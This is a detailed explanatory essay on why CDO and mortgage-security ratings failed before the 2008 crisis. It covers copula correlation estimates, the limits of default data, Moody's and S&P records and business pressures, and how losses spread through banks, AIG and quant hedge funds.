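The increase in correlation was also larger than the change from 0.20 to 0.60 suggests. The published results match the copula formula only if 0.20 is the number that multiplies X, which means that ρ is 0.04. About 97.5 percent of pools then have at least one default, as Coval and colleagues report, whereas a ρ of 0.20 would give about 85 percent. Their 0.60 likewise corresponds to a ρ of 0.36, so they increased ρ ninefold but only doubled the default probability.

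The doubled default probability is plausible because subprime loans made in 2005 and 2006 defaulted within a year about twice as often as Gerardi and colleagues' model, based on earlier loans, predicted.

The ordinary senior tranche was much less sensitive to the default probability. When that probability doubled, the tranche's rating fell to A+, but its expected payoff fell by only 0.01 percent. Coval and colleagues thought serious losses on such a tranche were implausible without an economic catastrophe, because the tranches below it would absorb losses of up to 12 percent of the pool. This helps explain why the top tranches of mortgage-backed securities did much better in the crisis than the top tranches of CDOs.

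The least realistic setting was the zero correlation between pools, because a national fall in house prices affects every pool of American mortgages. The copula formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If every number in the simulation stays the same but one shared factor drives all 40 pools, the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared loses money about 1.7 percent of the time, up from less than 0.01 percent. The rate for AAA debt in Fitch's historical figures is about 0.1 percent over five years. The supposedly AAA tranche would be almost as risky as the BBB− tranches inside it, even though the analyst had described every bond and pool correctly.

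A mistake about default probability can be hard to distinguish from a mistake about correlation. Consider a very large pool of independent bonds and a tranche that fails only if more than 12 percent of them default. If each bond has a 10 percent chance of default, the tranche never fails. Now suppose every bond has the same chance of default, but that chance is equally likely to be 5 percent or 15 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but the tranche fails half the time.

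Uncertainty about a number that applies to every bond therefore has the same effect as a shared shock. In 2006, the future path of house prices was such an uncertainty. An analyst who used the same default probability for every path left out correlation, whatever value of ρ went into the formula.

### How precisely anyone could estimate correlation

Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, examined how much an analyst could learn about these numbers from past defaults. In one of his examples, a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and the true ρ is 0.20. A senior tranche that bears losses between 12 and 15 percent of the pool then has a 1.07 percent chance of a loss. An analyst who used a ρ of 0.15 would understate the tranche's risk by more than half, and one who used 0.25 would overstate it by 75 percent.

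Heitfield used the Cramér–Rao bound to find out whether data could distinguish a ρ of 0.15 from one of 0.20. The bound is the smallest possible variance for any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. It is large when different values of ρ would produce nearly the same pattern of defaults, because a record of defaults then gives little indication of which value is right, whatever the method of analysis. Doing better than the bound requires more or different data, or assumptions from outside the data.

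Moody's record of corporate bond defaults, probably the most comprehensive available, began in 1970. By 2008, it covered only seven separate five-year periods, with an average of about 400 companies in each rating grade per period. The number of periods is the main constraint because the shared factor, X, takes only one value in each. A record of a million companies over one period would show very precisely how many defaulted, but it would reflect only one value of X.

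The limit is easy to calculate if each period contains an unlimited number of bonds and the analyst uses only their defaults. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its error, is then at least about:

ρ × (1 − ρ) × √(2 / number of periods)

With ρ at 0.20 and seven periods of data, the standard error is almost 0.09, so an estimate of 0.11 or 0.29 would not be unusual. Underestimating ρ by only 0.05 more than halves the apparent risk of Heitfield's senior tranche. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 20 periods, or a century of data.

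Heitfield simulated how such errors would affect an analyst's view of a tranche. In one case, the analyst had data on 100 bonds in each of 20 separate periods, showing only which bonds defaulted and how much investors lost on them. The 90 percent confidence interval for the senior tranche's default probability ran from 0.17 to 3.30 percent, when the true value was 1.07 percent. The same amount of data gave a much narrower interval, from 0.56 to 1.71 percent, for an ordinary bond with a true default probability of 1 percent.

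In Fitch's historical data, a five-year default rate of 0.17 percent falls between AAA and AA+, and a rate of 3.30 percent falls between BBB and BBB−. An analyst with a century of data and a correct formula could therefore have given this tranche almost any investment grade. Heitfield concludes that the safest CDO tranches are probably the hardest to evaluate, because they depend on the rarest events. He adds that real estimates were probably worse than his simulated ones, because real pools mixed different kinds of debt and the true pattern of defaults might not follow the formula.

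Share prices and changes in credit ratings can help, because they show how companies are doing even when none of them default. Heitfield found that somewhat noisy information of this kind improved the estimate of ρ about as much as having four times as many companies. With it, the interval for the senior tranche narrowed to 0.33 to 2.47 percent, though the highest plausible risk was still more than seven times the lowest.

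Mortgage analysts had less data for estimating the default correlation ρ. Homeowners have no share price, and the record of large-scale subprime lending covered only one or two separate five-year periods, when house prices were rising, so no statistical method could have produced a reliable ρ from defaults alone.

House prices offered a partial way around the problem. They can serve as X for mortgages, and Shiller's price series went back to 1890. An analyst could estimate how defaults respond to a fall in prices and then assign a probability to such a fall, as Lehman's analysts did. This replaces a correlation that nobody could measure with a probability that people could debate using a century of evidence. The result is still uncertain, because a century contains few national housing slumps and borrowers may respond differently in future.

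Random estimation error also cannot explain why the mistakes before the crisis went in the same direction. In Heitfield's simulations, some estimates were too high and others too low, and the median was close to the truth. If each analyst had studied a different stretch of history, many would have been too cautious. But analysts in 2006 all had the same few years of American data, in which house prices rose. One misleading sample could therefore make thousands of securities look safer than they were.

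### What researchers and central bankers knew beforehand

Heitfield wrote his draft in June 2008, when highly rated mortgage CDOs had already suffered heavy losses. *Measuring portfolio credit risk*, a similar article on company debt, had appeared in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements on 14 March 2007, the month before New Century's bankruptcy. It reported that putting the wrong numbers into a well-known credit model could substantially change a portfolio's measured risk, while flaws in the model itself generally mattered much less.

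Tarashev and Zhu (2007) published the fuller version, *Modelling and calibration errors in measures of portfolio credit risk*, in June. They treated estimates of default risk and correlation for 10,891 companies as true and built 3,000 imaginary portfolios of 1,000 loans each. For each portfolio, they calculated how much capital a bank would need to cover unexpected losses in all but the worst one year in a thousand. The required capital averaged 3.31 percent of the amount lent. They then introduced one kind of error at a time.

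| Source of error | Effect on the estimated capital |
|---|---|
| One shared factor in place of many | About 1% too low |
| Treating 1,000 loans as an infinite number | About 5% too low |
| Average correlation wrong by one percentage point | About 8% too high or too low |
| Estimating correlations from 5 to 10 years of monthly data | Up to 30–45% too high or too low |
| Normal distribution in place of one with fatter tails | 18–46% too low |

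Tarashev and Zhu express the last effect the other way round, as an increase of 22 to 86 percent when distributions with fatter tails replace the normal distribution. The largest increase came from the distribution that best matched their data on companies, though they warned that the data covered only 59 months and might contain errors. Using only one shared factor caused almost no error for these portfolios, although it looks like the crudest part of the model.

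The study, available by the summer of 2007, showed that correlation estimates were fragile even for large companies with years of share prices. It did not cover mortgages or tranches, and the same errors have more serious effects on a senior tranche. It also came too late to stop the boom, because lenders had already made most of the troubled loans.

The Committee on the Global Financial System, a committee of central banks, published an earlier warning in January 2005, when there was still time to act on it. For its report, *The role of ratings in structured finance*, a working group from 16 central banks and the Bank for International Settlements studied how the rating agencies assessed CDOs and other sliced securities. The group found that the agencies' methods "may not sufficiently approximate the tails of pool loss distributions", so their models might understate the chance of very large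 losses.

The working group was concerned because default data were scarce, experts disagreed on how to model correlation, and rating agencies used different assumptions about it. Two securities with the same rating could also carry very different risks of a large loss. The group warned investors that "hidden concentrations" could cause unexpectedly high losses if investors had underestimated correlation. It added that extreme events might have unanticipated consequences for the whole financial system.

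However, the group worried much more about correlation in CDOs than in ordinary pools of home loans. It expected a pool of thousands of similar mortgages to have "stable, predictable loss distributions" because of the law of large numbers, which makes the average of many independent cases easy to predict. In the copula formula, averaging cancels out E but not X, however many mortgages the pool holds.

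The group came closer to the problem in a footnote, which noted that securities backed by loans on factory-built homes accounted for 45 percent of American downgrades of asset-backed securities in 2003 and 56 percent of all defaults up to then. The group took this as a sign that the law of large numbers might not apply to subprime loans. It did not apply this to CDOs built from subprime securities, where the error would be largest.

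Between January and April 2004, central banks interviewed large investors in 13 countries for the study. A substantial proportion avoided CDOs, partly because they found them hard to analyse. Some doubted that rating agencies or anyone else could accurately assess CDOs made from other asset-backed securities. A few admitted that the higher returns on such securities had attracted them anyway.

The concern also appeared in shorter, more accessible publications. Fender and Mitchell (2005) argued in *Structured finance* that the complexity of these securities encouraged investors to rely more on ratings, even though ratings could not fully capture the risk. The trade publication GlobalCapital also covered the committee's findings, in *Investors Warned Not To Take Ratings At Face Value*.

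By 2005, specialists knew that correlation estimates were unreliable and that senior tranches depended on them. Even if nobody could measure the correlation between subprime securities, central bankers and cautious investors had reason to distrust the estimates.

It is harder to say that anyone ignored the committee's warning, because the committee asked for little. The working group thought that sliced securities probably made the financial system more efficient, and that the more sophisticated ones were still a small part of the credit market. It asked investors to do their own analysis and central banks to stay vigilant, which central banks could have done fully without restraining any bank.

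Methods for dealing with an uncertain correlation also already existed. The simplest is to recalculate a tranche's risk with a much worse value of ρ and see whether the tranche still deserves its rating. A Bayesian approach instead averages the risk over all plausible values of ρ rather than relying on one best estimate. According to Heitfield, Christoff Gössl had described a version of this approach for credit portfolios in a July 2005 working paper.

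In the large-pool example, a Bayesian analyst who thought default rates of 5 and 15 percent equally likely would put the tranche's chance of failure at one half, while an analyst who used the average rate of 10 percent would put it at zero. Coval and colleagues recommend the Bayesian approach for rating CDOs, and accept that issuers could then create far fewer AAA securities.

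## Rating agency records: the correlations assumed and how the securities performed

After the crash, congressional investigators collected the rating agencies' emails, model settings and testimony. These records include the correlations that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed for mortgage securities. Many of these correlations began as guesses. The records also help distinguish three explanations for the bad ratings: the right data did not exist, the agencies failed to use data they could have obtained, or they bent their ratings to win business.

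### How Moody's rated a pool, and then a pool of pools

The rating of a mortgage CDO depended on earlier ratings. Mortgage analysts first rated the tranches of a pool of home loans. CDO analysts then took those ratings as given and estimated how likely the tranches were to fail together.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report, describes the method Moody's published for subprime pools. Analysts estimated a pool's average loss from features such as the borrowers' credit scores and the size of the loans relative to the value of the houses. They then assumed how much losses might vary around that average and calculated the expected loss on each tranche. The expected loss on a top-rated tranche could not exceed $16 per $1 million over five years.

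Moody's accounted for correlation through the spread of losses it assumed for each pool. It used a narrower spread for pools that held more loans or covered more regions, but neither feature helps when house prices fall nationwide.

In 2003 Moody's introduced a model that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Moody's did not start using a version for subprime loans until late 2006. Until then, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, it rated subprime pools by comparing them with others it had already rated. Any mistake in the older ratings carried over to the new ones.

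Witt (2010), in *Statement of Gary Witt*, explained the CDO method to the Commission. Witt had managed CDO analysts at Moody's until September 2005. For most of that time, Moody's replaced the real pool with a smaller imaginary pool of independent bonds. It called the number of imaginary bonds the "diversity score". For a very large pool of similar securities, the highest possible score is:

diversity score = 1 / default correlation

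Moody's assumed a default correlation of 0.14 between two subprime securities, so even a hundred of them counted as only about seven independent bonds.

Witt gave an example with $100 million of BBB bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless. The senior tranche is worth $70 million, so it fails only if more than 30 percent of the pool is lost. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000 with a diversity score of 10 and about 1 in 30,000 with a score of 20, which is clearly good enough for the top rating. If all the bonds fail together, the senior tranche has a 5 percent chance of failing.

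A CDO could raise its score by mixing prime and subprime mortgage securities, because Moody's assumed a correlation of only 0.03 between them. A large pool split equally between the two had an average assumed correlation of 0.085 and a score of almost 12, even though a fall in house prices would hurt both halves.

### Where the correlations came from

According to Witt, the original correlations were "educated guesses" from conversations with the analysts who rated each type of security. Moody's acknowledged in its September 2000 paper on the method that very few such securities had ever defaulted. It kept essentially the same correlations until the second half of 2005.

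The guesses did less harm in 2000, because CDOs then held a mixture of assets. A typical one had a third of its money in home loan securities, a quarter in commercial property, and much of the rest in things like credit card debt and aircraft leases. After 2001, aircraft leases, mutual fund fees and loans on factory-built homes all lost a lot of money. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, many bankers, investors and rating agencies decided that the variety itself had been the problem, because no manager could be an expert in so many fields. The chapter quotes one CDO manager who recalled that the industry wanted "more stable collateral" and found it in mortgages.

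CDOs thus became less diversified in response to losses, and the method was poorly suited to the assets they now held. Witt spent nights and weekends in 2004 working on a replacement that included correlation directly. He found that the old method gave much lower expected losses for top-rated tranches than either his own model or the Gaussian copula. Moody's chose the copula and introduced it for mortgage CDOs in June 2005, with new correlations based on more data.

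The new value of ρ, the weight of the shared factor, was 0.27 for two subprime securities issued a year apart and 0.04 for a prime and a subprime security. For securities with a 5 percent chance of default, these convert to default correlations of about 0.08 and 0.01. The 0.08 is lower than the 0.14 in the old method, but this does not mean that Moody's had become more lenient, because the old method treated its imaginary bonds as independent. Witt warns that only the resulting expected losses make a fair comparison. The 0.04 is harder to defend because it implies that prime and subprime mortgages are almost unrelated.

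S&P's model ran 100,000 simulations of each CDO. Richard Gugliada, who had led its CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that S&P used assumptions in place of historical data. S&P assumed a correlation of 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 out of 100 for mortgage securities. Gugliada said the crisis had shown that the mortgage figure should have been closer to 80 or 90. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* does not make clear whether these numbers are values of ρ or some other measure.

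If they are values of ρ, the copula formula shows how much the difference matters. In a very large pool of BBB securities that lose half their value when they default, a senior tranche covering the top 70 percent of the pool loses money only if more than 60 percent of the securities default.

| ρ | Senior tranche loses money if each security has a 5% chance of default | If each has a 10% chance |
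|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 7.6% |

At a ρ of 0.40, the tranche is close to the AAA standard of about 0.1 percent over five years, and at 0.80 it is more than ten times as risky. The last column shows the risk if the mortgage analysts had also graded the securities too high. The CDO analysts could not have noticed that mistake, because they took the chance of default from the grade.

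Witt agrees that Moody's correlations were too low, but argues that much higher ones would have been difficult to justify in 2005, because the historical data did not support them and the extra interest that investors demanded on top-rated mortgage CDOs had been falling for two years. The point about data is fair, but the falling interest is weak evidence because many investors were relying on the ratings. CDOs had also become the main buyers of BBB mortgage tranches, so the high prices of those tranches were partly a result of the agencies' own work.

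### A comparison with company loans

Agencies also underestimated correlation where the data were better, if a later estimate is right. In *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, Nickerson and Griffin (2017) studied collateralized loan obligations, which are CDOs made from loans to companies. The agencies assumed a default correlation of 0.01 for these loans before the crisis and 0.03 afterwards, but Nickerson and Griffin estimated it at 0.12. Their estimate includes both the observable risks that companies share and "frailty", a shared weakness that those risks do not explain.

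In a pool of bonds that each have a 5 percent chance of default, raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.12 increases the share that defaults in a very bad period from roughly 10 percent to roughly 29 percent.

The later estimate is for company loans, not mortgages. Homeowners and companies default for different reasons, and a correlation between whole loans differs from one between thin tranches of loan pools. But the estimate does suggest that the newness of subprime lending was not the only reason mortgage ratings failed. Moody's had decades of company default records, and the assumed correlation for company loans was still about a twelfth of the later estimate.

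### The data that did not exist

Like the banks, the agencies had little evidence of how subprime loans performed when house prices fell. One S&P employee wrote that the historical data in the models had "never included the performance of these types of residential mortgage loans". A former Moody's manager compared the exercise to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a century of Antarctic records.

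On 22 March 2007, Fitch held a conference call about the troubles in subprime securities. Robert Rodriguez of First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, later described the call in a speech quoted by the finance blog Naked Capitalism (2007). An associate of his asked what drove the rating model. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and annual house price growth in the low to middle single digits, as in the previous fifty years. The associate then asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, and Fitch replied that the model "would start to break down".

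This account of the phone call comes only from Rodriguez, who was proud of having avoided the securities. But First Pacific Advisors dates the speech to 28 June 2007, twelve days before the first mass downgrades, so he was not reinterpreting the call after the collapse. House prices had already fallen by about 2 percent from their peak at the start of 2007, so the market had reached the condition that Fitch said its model could not handle.

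The missing data are a weaker excuse than they seem, because an agency could have put an assumed fall in house prices into a model like the one Gerardi and colleagues built. In October 2006 Moody's own economic research subsidiary, which was separate from the ratings business, published a report predicting that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. The subsidiary also expected prices to crash in nearly 20 metropolitan areas.

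In April 2007, Moody's projected losses of 6 to 8 percent on most subprime pools from 2006 and did not expect many downgrades among securities rated A or higher. Twenty months earlier, Lehman's analysts had estimated losses of 17.1 percent in their meltdown scenario.

### The data that the agencies did not use

Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while subprime lending was growing and changing. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes a 2000 email in which Brian Clarkson, who ran the department that rated mortgage securities, suggested buying no more data until Moody's had worked out how to use what it had. He complained that analysts mostly rated mortgage deals by "arbitrary rule of thumb". Another manager replied that the most convincing reason to buy data was marketing, because S&P boasted about the size of its database.

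S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and on another 2.9 million in 2005. The 2002 data produced an equation in which adjustable-rate loans defaulted less often than fixed-rate ones. S&P thought this made no sense and left it out of the model. S&P was probably right to be suspicious, but the result was also a sign that recent history was a bad guide to these loans.

Frank Raiter, who headed S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the subcommittee that management would not pay for the work of turning the new data into a better model. His analysts had developed methods that captured some of the differences between loan types, and he believed these would have given an earlier warning. He said S&P already rated about 92 percent of the market, so a better model would not have brought in more revenue. S&P says it made "concerted efforts" to analyse the data. Raiter had reason to blame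 his former bosses, but *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) put weak oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission first among the causes.

Small errors also stayed in the models after staff had spotted them. In March 2006, an investor told S&P that its new CDO model treated two companies in the same region as correlated if they were in different local industries, but as uncorrelated if they were in the same local industry. An S&P employee had already reported the error, and S&P had decided to wait until the next update to fix it.

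### New models and old ratings

By mid-2006, S&P and Moody's had both concluded that subprime securities were riskier than their models had implied. S&P decided that investment-grade tranches needed 40 percent more protection against losses, and Moody's decided on about 30 percent more. *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* cites this tightening in defence of Moody's, which McDaniel led. He says the agency steadily raised its loss expectations between 2003 and 2006 and published warnings about the market.

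But neither agency used its revised model to recheck the subprime securities it had already rated, although both charged annual fees to keep those ratings up to date. S&P announced in a June 2006 email that there would be no "wholesale rating actions". Many of the older securities contained the same kinds of loans as the new ones, so the same grade could now mean different levels of risk, depending on which version of the model had produced it.

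The agencies told the subcommittee that a pool's payment record was a better guide than a model. That is reasonable for ten-year-old loans, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and their borrowers had been paying while they could still refinance.

In an internal email in October 2005, an S&P manager gave other reasons: a shortage of staff, a lack of suitable models for existing deals, and worry about how disruptive mass rating changes would be. The same worry delayed S&P's new CDO model. It seemed ready in the summer of 2005, but S&P took more than a year to introduce it while managers argued over existing deals. The head of the CDO group wrote that S&P lacked the capacity to rerun them all, and that some colleagues doubted doing so would be "the responsible thing to do to the market".

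Retesting would have revealed only part of the danger. A tranche that could survive a 6 percent loss on its pool would survive 8.4 percent with 40 percent more protection, but the forecast loss on typical 2005 pools eventually reached about 22 percent. Still, downgrades in 2006 would have warned investors a year earlier, when CDO managers were still buying, and made it harder for banks to exploit the gap between S&P's old and new models. One CDO trader repeated a theory that banks had packed bad loans into deals in late June 2006 to get them rated before the new model took effect.

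### Pressure to win business

The issuer of a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and could go to another agency if it did not like the rating. In 2004 S&P managers discussed adjusting the criteria for one type of CDO because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals". Richard Michalek, a Moody's lawyer known for reading documents closely, testified that several banks had asked Moody's to keep him off their deals. Witt, his manager at the time, confirms that Goldman Sachs made such a request and that he agreed to it, partly because he feared that a complaint to his superiors would get Michalek fired.

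Witt testified that his instructions were to get the ratings right first and maximise profits second, and that he could lose business if he could explain why. His account does not support the simple explanation that managers told analysts to sell good ratings. He recalled that when Moody's tightened its standards for commercial property at the start of the crisis, its share of that market fell from about 75 to 25 percent. Moody's accepted the loss, but any manager could see how much business stricter standards could lose.

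He is more critical of the lack of money and time. The number of deals grew by 50 percent a year, investment banks hired away his best people, and his boss once refused to pay an extra $20,000 for an expert he wanted. His group could do almost no research. With its large profits, the agency could have afforded both the people and the data it failed to use.

Statistics on the finished deals point to pressure more directly. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDO ratings before the crisis, found that Moody's and S&P often disagreed considerably about default correlation and even about the quality of the securities inside a CDO, yet their AAA tranches were typically the same size. If one agency's model supports an AAA tranche of 70 percent and the other's supports 76 percent, they can only agree on a size if at least one of them departs from its model. A later version of the study found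 that agencies raised ratings beyond what their models supported when their competitor had more lenient assumptions.

Investors paid extra for CDOs with two ratings, presumably because they thought a second rating made the securities safer. Yet AAA tranches rated by two agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. A second rating gives investors very little new information if the agency adjusts it to match a rival's.

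*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, found by contrast that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded. This fits "rating shopping", in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and keeps the most favorable one. Both patterns may be real, because the other study measured defaults of AAA CDO tranches and this one measured downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz also note that more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, which limits how much rating shopping can explain. They put more blame on models that left out correlation caused by the whole economy.

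### How the securities performed

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff tracked securities that Moody's had rated in 2006. They counted a security as impaired if it failed to make any promised repayment of principal.

| Securities issued in 2006 | Downgraded | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed, AAA | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| Mortgage-backed, BBB | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Mortgage CDO, AAA | Over 90% | About 80% |
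| Mortgage CDO, BBB | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The table shows the share of securities that failed, not the dollars lost. A tranche that fell one dollar short counts the same as one that paid nothing, so the table may exaggerate the damage, especially to AAA mortgage-backed securities. Still, AAA tranches of CDOs failed about eight times as often as AAA tranches of mortgage-backed securities, and about as often as the BBB tranches that many CDOs were made from, so the second round of pooling had produced almost no safety.

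The way CDOs were built from mortgage-backed securities explains most of this. In the staff's outline of a typical mortgage-backed security, the AAA tranches make up 80 percent of the pool, the BBB tranche makes up only 3 percent, and another 2 percent ranks below it. In their outline of a CDO built from BBB tranches, 76 percent is rated AAA. We can suppose that every mortgage pool suffers the same loss, and ignore the extra interest that would absorb some of it.

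| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the AAA part of the CDO | Loss on the AAA mortgage-backed tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 33% | 12% | 0 |
| 4% | 67% | 56% | 0 |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 22% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |

A 5 percent loss across the original pools wipes out the whole CDO, while the pools' AAA tranches lose nothing until losses pass 20 percent. Real pools differed, and many CDOs also held some better tranches, so the thresholds were less sharp. But the BBB tranches were so thin that a moderate shared loss was enough to destroy nearly all of them.

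The mortgage analysts had also made a serious mistake, since BBB securities should not fail more than 80 percent of the time. The failure rate alone cannot show how much of the mistake was in the default probability and how much was in the correlation. In the copula formula, with a 5 percent chance of default and a ρ of 0.40, more than 80 percent of a very large group would default in about one five-year period in 7,000. Raising ρ to 0.80 changes that to about one in 84, while doubling the default probability to 10 percent and leaving ρ at 0.40 changes it to about one in 900. A higher correlation therefore explains the result better than a doubled default probability does.

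The worst error was still in the second round, in how the CDO analysts treated the BBB tranches. Buyers of BBB tranches knew they were taking some risk and earned more interest for it. But CDOs turned about three-quarters of that risk into securities that banks and insurers treated as almost riskless, and some of the largest firms kept those securities themselves.

### Mortgage analysts and CDO analysts

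The analysts who rated the CDOs mostly did not study home loans. Witt traded interest-rate derivatives before he joined Moody's, and his group had first built its method for corporate bonds and emerging-market debt. He describes CDO ratings as derivative because their most important input was the ratings of the securities in the pool. He learned what was happening in the mortgage ratings group partly from the press and other people in the market.

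Witt valued having a public, objective method that outsiders could check, which was possible only because the CDO analysts started from published grades. But the separation left nobody responsible for asking what would happen to both layers if house prices fell. One S&P manager, preparing a presentation, asked colleagues for "a crash course on the 'hidden risks in CDO's of RMBS'" (residential mortgage-backed securities).

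Buyers had a similar gap in expertise. Insurers who knew mortgages had once analysed and guaranteed many of the deals, but they withdrew as CDOs took over the market for the lower tranches. Mark Adelson, then an analyst at Nomura Securities, told the Commission that the new CDO managers and investors were mostly not mortgage or property professionals. *The CDO Machine* quotes his testimony: "They are derivatives folks." UBS had divided its own analysts in the same way.

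On 23 March 2007, the day after the Fitch call, Moody's published an exercise that combined the two kinds of knowledge, which required no new data. Moody's assumed that 10 percent of the securities in an all-subprime CDO defaulted at once, with investors recovering a fifth of their money, and that the rest fell four grades. Every bond the CDO had issued would then need a downgrade, and all those rated below AAA would become junk. Moody's said the scenario was not a forecast. After the first mass downgrades on 10 July, Moody's rated another $51 billion of CDOs, 88 percent of them AAA.

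## Balance sheets: which firms held the same risk, and who could see it

When the top-rated CDO tranches failed, the banks that had created them still held many of them, even though selling mortgage securities was a way to spread the risk of home loans among many investors. According to *The CDO Machine*, the greatest losses fell on big CDO arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on companies that had guaranteed CDOs, such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA.

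### Where the losses fell

Foote and colleagues use a list of subprime losses that Bloomberg compiled in June 2008. Six of the ten biggest losers were Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, HSBC, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, all of which had turned subprime loans into securities and also owned companies that made such loans. Bear Stearns is missing from the list only because JPMorgan had taken it over in March. Bear's executives were major investors in two of its hedge funds, which reported enormous subprime losses in June 2007. Across all financial institutions, losses totaled hundreds of billions of dollars.

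The list is biased towards large firms, which have more money to lose, and it predates the failures of Lehman and AIG. It is still evidence against the idea that the industry had passed its worst risks to outsiders.

Much of the damage came from "super-senior" tranches, which ranked above even the AAA tranches of CDOs. *The Madness*, another chapter of the official report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), gives several reasons why banks kept them. Regulators required less capital against highly rated securities. For securities held for trading, banks could calculate the required capital with their own models, which relied on past price movements. Super-senior prices had barely moved, so Citigroup judged that some of these tranches needed almost no capital. It also kept tranches that it could have sold only at a loss, and valued them at more than buyers would pay. This made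 creating new CDOs look more profitable than it was.

When banks did sell, the risk often stayed in the same market. Managers of other CDOs bought most of the middle tranches, and CDOs arranged by Merrill often bought tranches of other Merrill CDOs. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described an understanding on Wall Street: "you buy my BBB tranche and I'll buy yours."

Hedge funds bought many of the lowest tranches but often bet against other tranches. An FCIC survey found that several medium-sized funds bought more than $1.4 billion of the lowest tranches in the second half of 2006, while making almost $3 billion of bets against middle tranches. These funds stood to gain from a crash, and the big banks were often on the other side of such bets.

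### AIG

AIG took on super-senior risk without buying the tranches. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps on them for regular fees.

Some of its executives became worried in 2005. In July, Andrew Forster wrote to colleagues that they were taking on "a huge amount of sub prime mortgage exposure". A consultant had told his colleague Gene Park that subprime and similar loans made up only a small part of the CDOs, but another employee checked and found the share was far higher. After weeks of research, Park and others concluded that the fees were too low for the risk. On 28 February 2006, Park wrote to the head of the subsidiary, Joseph Cassano, that they would tell the banks AIG was no longer comfortable with CDOs that depended so heavily on subprime mortgages.

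AIG stopped taking new business of this kind but completed deals already in progress, including one on a CDO that was 93 percent subprime. Its swaps on CDOs of this general type had grown fivefold, and it had hedged very little of the subprime risk. One banker told Park that other firms would replace AIG. Merrill turned to smaller bond insurers and increasingly kept super-senior tranches without insurance. AIG's executives had judged the risk correctly, but their withdrawal mostly moved new risk to other firms.

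The contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the market value of the tranches fell, even if no tranche had defaulted. Park told the FCIC that he and most others at AIG did not know this, although Cassano said he did. In its filings to investors, AIG mentioned only the collateral demands that a downgrade of its own credit rating could trigger.

The distinction mattered because prices fell long before the final losses were known. After AIG's rescue, a fund set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York acquired many of the CDO securities that AIG had guaranteed. The FCIC staff traced 139 of the fund's securities that had started with the top rating and found that 134 were later downgraded, but only 55 fell to the two lowest grades. An insurer that had to pay only for actual defaults would have had more time. By March 2009, the rescue had cost taxpayers over $150 billion, according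 to Senate testimony by the law professor John Coffee (2009).

### How one loss became many

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $96 of debt and $4 of capital, and loses $1 on mortgage securities. Its lenders will not accept leverage above 25 to 1, so it has to sell assets and repay debt.

| | Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | $100 | $96 | $4 | 25 |
| After losing $1 | $99 | $96 | $3 | 33 |
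| After selling $24 of assets | $75 | $72 | $3 | 25 |

A $1 loss has led the bank to sell $24 of assets. If few buyers want mortgage securities, the bank will sell whatever it can, such as shares or company bonds. Suppose these sales push the prices of those assets down by 1 percent. The damage from mortgage securities then spreads to a second bank that has the same leverage but holds only shares and company bonds. That bank also loses $1 and must sell $24 of its assets.

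Short-term borrowing speeds this up. Investment banks financed much of their business with loans, often backed by securities, that lenders could refuse to renew within days. If a lender that used to lend $98 against $100 of securities will now lend only $90, the borrower must immediately find $8 elsewhere or sell assets.

Lenders may do this even to a sound firm if they cannot tell which firms are sound. Foote and colleagues think their comparison with a used car of unknown mileage fits this stage of the crisis. Everyone knew the industry faced huge losses, but not which firms would bear them, so trading stopped. They think this ignorance among financial firms did more damage than any ignorance among the original buyers of mortgage securities.

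Bear Stearns shows how quickly a firm could lose its cash. On 13 March 2008, its board heard that $12 billion to $15 billion of the firm's $17 billion in cash, or at least 70 percent, had left in two days, according to minutes cited by the FCIC. In the same week, many trading partners moved their derivatives contracts with Bear to other firms.

Citigroup had also promised to support some of its CDOs if investors stopped buying the CDOs' short-term debt. These guarantees, known as liquidity puts, worked like insurance against a market panic, so Citigroup would have to provide money just when other lenders were withdrawing it. Citigroup had given them before its treasury department ended the practice.

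### The hedge funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of hedge funds that invested mainly in shares suffered large losses at the same time. They used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, and balanced the two sides so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on their returns. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, investigated how these funds lost money together.

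The funds lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, although the overall market moved little. Most kept losing on Thursday, when American shares fell by nearly 3 percent. Prices largely reversed on Friday, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery. Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5 to 30 percent so far that month. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price changes followed a normal distribution, even one such move would be practically impossible, so it is more likely that the risk models had left something out.

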